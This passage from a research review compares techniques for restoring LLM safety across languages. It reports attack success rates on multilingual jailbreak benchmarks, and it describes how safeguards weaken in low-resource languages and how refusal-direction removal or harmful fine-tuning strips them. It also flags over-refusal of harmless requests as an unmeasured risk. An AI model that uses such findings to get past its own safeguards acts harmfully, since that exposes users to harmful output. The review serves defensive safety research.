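Liang and colleagues tested seven small models on 313 harmful prompts in each of eight languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. They also tested a method from Zhao, Hu and colleagues' *MPO* that uses a model's English safety behaviour to guide training in other languages. The table shows the percentage of replies across all eight languages that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, calculated from the counts in Liang and colleagues' paper.

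| Model | Unmodified | Edited | MPO | MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 60.9 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 21.4 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The edit made every model safer. It did better than MPO on the Llama models and worse on the Qwen models, and combining the two gave the lowest rate of unsafe replies each time. The edit helped less in Bengali, which had the most unsafe replies on six of the seven models. On those six, it cut unsafe Bengali replies by 16 to 41%, compared with 44 to 77% for the other languages together. In Hebrew, unsafe replies rose slightly on both Llama models. The researchers tested the edit on new prompts but in the same eight languages they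 had used to compute it, although the paper calls the test "zero-shot".

The method mostly preserved general ability. On Qwen2.5-7B, scores on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and on a multilingual version of MMLU both fell by less than half a point. The largest losses were about 2.5 points. Although the method needs no training, its results depend on the data used for the penalty terms. In one variant that left out part of this data, Llama-3.2-1B's MGSM score dropped almost to zero, and its rate of unsafe replies rose to 69%, compared with 28% for the unmodified model.

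The edit may make models more cautious in general, as well as carrying English behaviour over to other languages. Unsafe English replies fell on every model, for example from 61 to 14 on Qwen2.5-3B, whereas an edit that only moved other languages towards English should leave English about as safe as before. On Qwen2.5-3B, Chinese and Vietnamese also became far safer than English was before the edit. More caution could mean more refusals of harmless requests, but the paper does not report how often the edited models refuse them.

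### Soteria

*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) selects attention heads by how much each head helps with ordinary tasks in a given language, such as naming a country's capital or giving the opposite of a word. Each prompt contains several solved examples and one open question. The researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, which makes a correct reply less likely. They then replace one head's output with its average from the unshuffled prompts. The head scores highly if this makes the correct answer more likely again. The selection uses no harmful prompts, although the abstract describes the selected heads as "most responsible for harmful content generation".

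Harm enters at the next step. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtract the original weights from the copy's weights to get a harm vector $H$. The repaired weights are

$$\theta'=\theta-\lambda\,(m\odot H)$$

where $m$ is 1 for the output weights of the selected heads and 0 for everything else. If harmful training raised one of these weights from 0.50 to 0.58, then with $\lambda=1$ the repair lowers it to 0.42.

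The method edits half of all the attention heads but changes only their output weights, which make up about 3% of the model's weights.

One version selects heads separately for each language. Another uses a single set for all languages, made up of heads that rank highly in at least three quarters of them. The table shows attack success rates (%) on MultiJail before and after the single-set repair, averaged from the paper's results. The low-resource languages are Bengali, Tamil and Telugu.

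| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 → 19.0 | 43.5 → 24.8 | 38.7 → 23.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 22.8 → 11.2 | 21.5 → 11.5 | 30.3 → 24.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.6 → 16.0 | 29.3 → 22.8 | 11.7 → 2.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.4 → 4.4 | 24.0 → 18.0 | 21.7 → 19.3 |

The repair helped in every group, though on Qwen2 and Phi it helped much less in low-resource languages. On XThreatBench, a second set of harmful prompts that the team wrote, Phi became less safe in five of the 12 languages, including Thai, where attack success rose from 5% to 16%. The team also left out replies that GPT-4o, the judge, declined to rate, which may have included some of the most harmful ones.

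Scores barely changed on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Llama's MMLU score, for instance, went from 73.0 to 72.9. But both tests are in English, and Soteria edits heads chosen because a particular language depends on them, so any damage from editing the Bengali heads would be most likely to appear in Bengali. Banerjee and colleagues also do not report how often the edited models refuse harmless requests.

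Soteria may work partly by making harmful answers less likely instead of restoring refusals, since some of its protection seems to survive when the model's refusal direction is removed. After this attack, the original Llama gave harmful answers to 61% of MultiJail prompts in low-resource languages, while the repaired Llama did so for 36%.

### Training only the English safety neurons

Zhang and colleagues argue that languages are safer when they share more safety neurons with English, and their method, neuron expansion, tries to increase the number shared. They take the English jailbreak prompts and refusals that they had used to find these neurons, translate them into other languages, and train the model on all the versions together. Only the English safety neurons can change:

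$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\big(M\odot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for those neurons and 0 elsewhere, and $\eta$ is the size of each training step. The method updates 0.51 to 0.57% of the parameters. Afterwards, the other languages shared more safety neurons with English than before.

The researchers compared it with training the whole model and with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a correction to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 64 has about 524,000 trainable numbers, or 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The next table shows attack success rates on MultiJail in seven languages and general ability scores in five, all in percent.

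| Model and training | Attack success | MGSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 10.93 | 54.65 | 79.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B, whole model | 8.84 | 23.86 | 12.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B, neuron expansion | 1.59 | 55.51 | 79.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 19.86 | 55.11 | 84.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, whole model | 9.25 | 52.33 | 79.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 19.55 | 56.23 | 78.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, neuron expansion | 8.75 | 56.43 | 84.08 |

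Neuron expansion was the safest option on both models and barely reduced general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut attack success from 31.47% to 2.22%. Training all of Gemma's weights left it with an MMLU score of 12.88%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had probably started refusing the questions or answering in the wrong format.

The table omits LoRA on Gemma because its attack success rates on both benchmarks (33.06% and 2.66%) are identical to those for Llama, which looks like a copying error. The LoRA comparison therefore depends mainly on the Qwen results.

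The translated data matter as much as the choice of neurons. When the researchers trained Gemma's English safety neurons on English data alone, attack success on AdvBench-x rose from 7.77% to 42.88%. Some of the benefit reaches languages missing from the training data. Training without Bengali examples still reduced the success of Bengali attacks on Llama from around 70% to about 14% on the two benchmarks, though adding Bengali examples reduced it further, to 0.6% and 6.0%.

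The training data contain no harmless requests, so models could learn to refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues offer only a few sample replies as evidence that this didn't happen, including a recipe for a "chocolate bomb" dessert. Shi and colleagues, who trained safety neurons in a similar way in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, measured over-refusal. The repaired model answered 98% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 100%, and its refusal rate on harmless questions about images rose from 6.80% to 7.34%. These results are encouraging, but the harmless prompts were a poor test of over-refusal in low-resource languages.

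### Fine-tuning through the safety kernel

Xie and colleagues use LoRA but let it act only on the safety kernel, the set of MLP output coordinates that scored highly in all six of their languages. For an input $u$, the output becomes

$$\tilde{h}=Wu+M\odot\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}BAu\right)$$

where $B$ and $A$ are the thin matrices, $r$ is their rank, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $M$ blocks it everywhere outside the kernel. They compared this with ordinary LoRA and with masks made from two other sets. One has the same size as the kernel but comes from English alone, and the other combines the safety neurons of all six languages. The table gives average attack success on MultiJail and general ability scores, in percent.

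| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 16.40 | 72.6 | 56.0 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 5.50 | 71.3 | 44.4 |
| English set | 8.31 | 72.3 | 45.0 |
| Combined set | 6.35 | 72.3 | 58.5 |
| Kernel | 7.52 | 72.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 26.51 | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.71 | 65.9 | 38.1 |
| English set | 6.77 | 67.1 | 43.9 |
| Combined set | 4.87 | 67.2 | 46.2 |
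| Kernel | 5.30 | 67.0 | 46.1 |

Ordinary LoRA made the models safest here, but it barely helped Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' study. LoRA's performance as a baseline clearly depends on the training data and settings. Here it also lowered scores on MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, by 9 to 12 points, a loss that training through the kernel almost entirely avoided.

Xie and colleagues also tested Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian, which they had not used to find the kernel. The average attack success rate fell from 14.41% to 8.95% on Qwen and from 18.67% to 4.76% on Llama. They do not report how often the models refused harmless requests.

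### Does a successful repair reveal the cause?

Each of these papers treats its success as evidence that it changed the right components, but a repair can also work by compensating for a fault elsewhere. Suppose a model refuses when the contributions of two neurons add up to more than 4. In English each contributes 3, but in Yoruba the second contributes nothing. Training the first neuron to contribute 5 would restore refusal in Yoruba, even though nothing was wrong with that neuron.

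Two of the studies measured how much the choice of neurons matters by training an equal number of random neurons on the same data. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model and test | No training | Random neurons | Safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 10.93 | 5.12 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.86 | 19.46 | 8.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.47 | 13.06 | 2.22 |
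| Qwen3-VL-8B, dangerous images | 30.71 | 7.66 | 6.19 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, dangerous text | 19.57 | 7.34 | 5.47 |

On Gemma and Llama, training random neurons produced more than 60% of the full improvement, although Zhang and colleagues call these gains marginal. In the vision-language model, it produced 94% of the improvement for dangerous images and 87% for dangerous text. Most of the improvement in these cases therefore came from training on refusals, whichever neurons were trained. On Qwen3-8B, however, training random neurons had almost no effect on MultiJail results, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered there.

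Even that result does not show that the safety neurons were at fault. Zhang and colleagues selected neurons that strongly affect the model's output, and such neurons may be easier to train than random ones. A fairer control would use neurons with an equally large effect on the output but no special connection to safety.

The kernel study did not train a random set of coordinates as a control. Its English set of equal size achieved 91% of the kernel's safety gain on Qwen and 93% on Llama, so being shared across languages added little to safety. Sharing mattered more for mathematics, especially on Qwen. When Xie and colleagues added refusal activations to the kernel without training, Llama's attack success fell by only about 5 points, while training through the same coordinates cut it by 21 points. The two tests used different languages, so the comparison is rough, but training probably did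 more than supply the kernel's missing activations.

Liang and colleagues did not try random neurons either, although this is an obvious test because the calculation can produce an edit for any set of neurons. When they edited neurons chosen by a probe, Llama-3.2-1B gave unsafe replies to 14.9% of prompts, slightly better than the 17.5% with neurons chosen by their own method. The two methods may have picked many of the same neurons, or the choice of neurons may not matter much.

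For Soteria, the closest control subtracted the largest 3% of the harm vector, wherever in the model those weights were. On Llama in high-resource languages, this left attack success at 30 to 35%, compared with 15 to 20% for Soteria, so the choice of weights matters. But the control changed many kinds of weights, not just the output weights of attention heads, and the researchers did not test editing a random half of the heads. They therefore cannot tell whether the edit works because of the heads' role in a language.

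More specific evidence could support a claim about the cause. If the model answers harmful Bengali prompts because they activate the English safety neurons too weakly, the prompts it answers should be the ones with the weakest activations. Raising only those neurons' activations to their English level should restore refusals, and the model should still answer harmless Bengali requests.

### Weight changes compared with steering

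Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated weight edits from a small set of prompt pairs to make models resist instructions to lie or be sexist (*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*). They point out that changing or deleting instructions in the prompt cannot undo an edit stored in the weights. On two tests of lying, honest replies were 6.2 and 4.6 percentage points more frequent than with the best alternative, though the gain was clear on only three of five models. They did not study differences between languages.

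The main practical differences between the methods are as follows.

| | Steering | Calculated edit | Soteria | Training selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included in downloaded weights | no | yes | yes | yes |
| How to reverse it | switch it off | subtract the edit | add the harm vector back | restore the saved weights or remove the adapter |
| What it takes to create | recorded activations | recorded activations | a copy fine-tuned to be harmful | gradients and refusals in several languages |
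| What it takes to run | software that changes activations | ordinary software | ordinary software | ordinary software |

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so a customer who reaches a model only through a company's website or API cannot use them. Soteria also requires someone to build a deliberately harmful model and keep it secure.

A weight change applies to every prompt, whereas conditional steering can skip prompts that its classifier doesn't flag as harmful. Sparse weight editing is meant to be similarly selective by penalizing changes in how the model processes harmless prompts. Without refusal rates for harmless requests, we can't tell how well this works.

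### Mixed prompts and later fine-tuning

None of the papers on the four text-only methods reports a test on code-mixed prompts. With the version of Soteria that edits heads separately for each language, someone would have to decide which edited model should handle a prompt in Hindi and English. Its developers list accurate language identification as a requirement. The single-set version avoids this choice. The penalty in sparse weight editing covers harmless monolingual prompts, so it may not stop the edited neurons from reacting to harmless mixed ones. Neuron expansion and Safety Kernel fine-tuning would be the easiest to adapt, by adding harmful and harmless mixed prompts to the training data.

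The four papers also do not report whether their repairs survive further fine-tuning, which is common with open models. They might not, because as few as 50 harmful examples weakened Tiny Aya's safeguards in the Cohere Labs project. Freezing the repaired neurons might not prevent this. When Poppi and colleagues froze the weights that mattered most in every language, harmful training still removed refusals by changing other weights. A first test could fine-tune a repaired model and the original on the same harmless data, then measure how much of the safety difference between them remains in each language.
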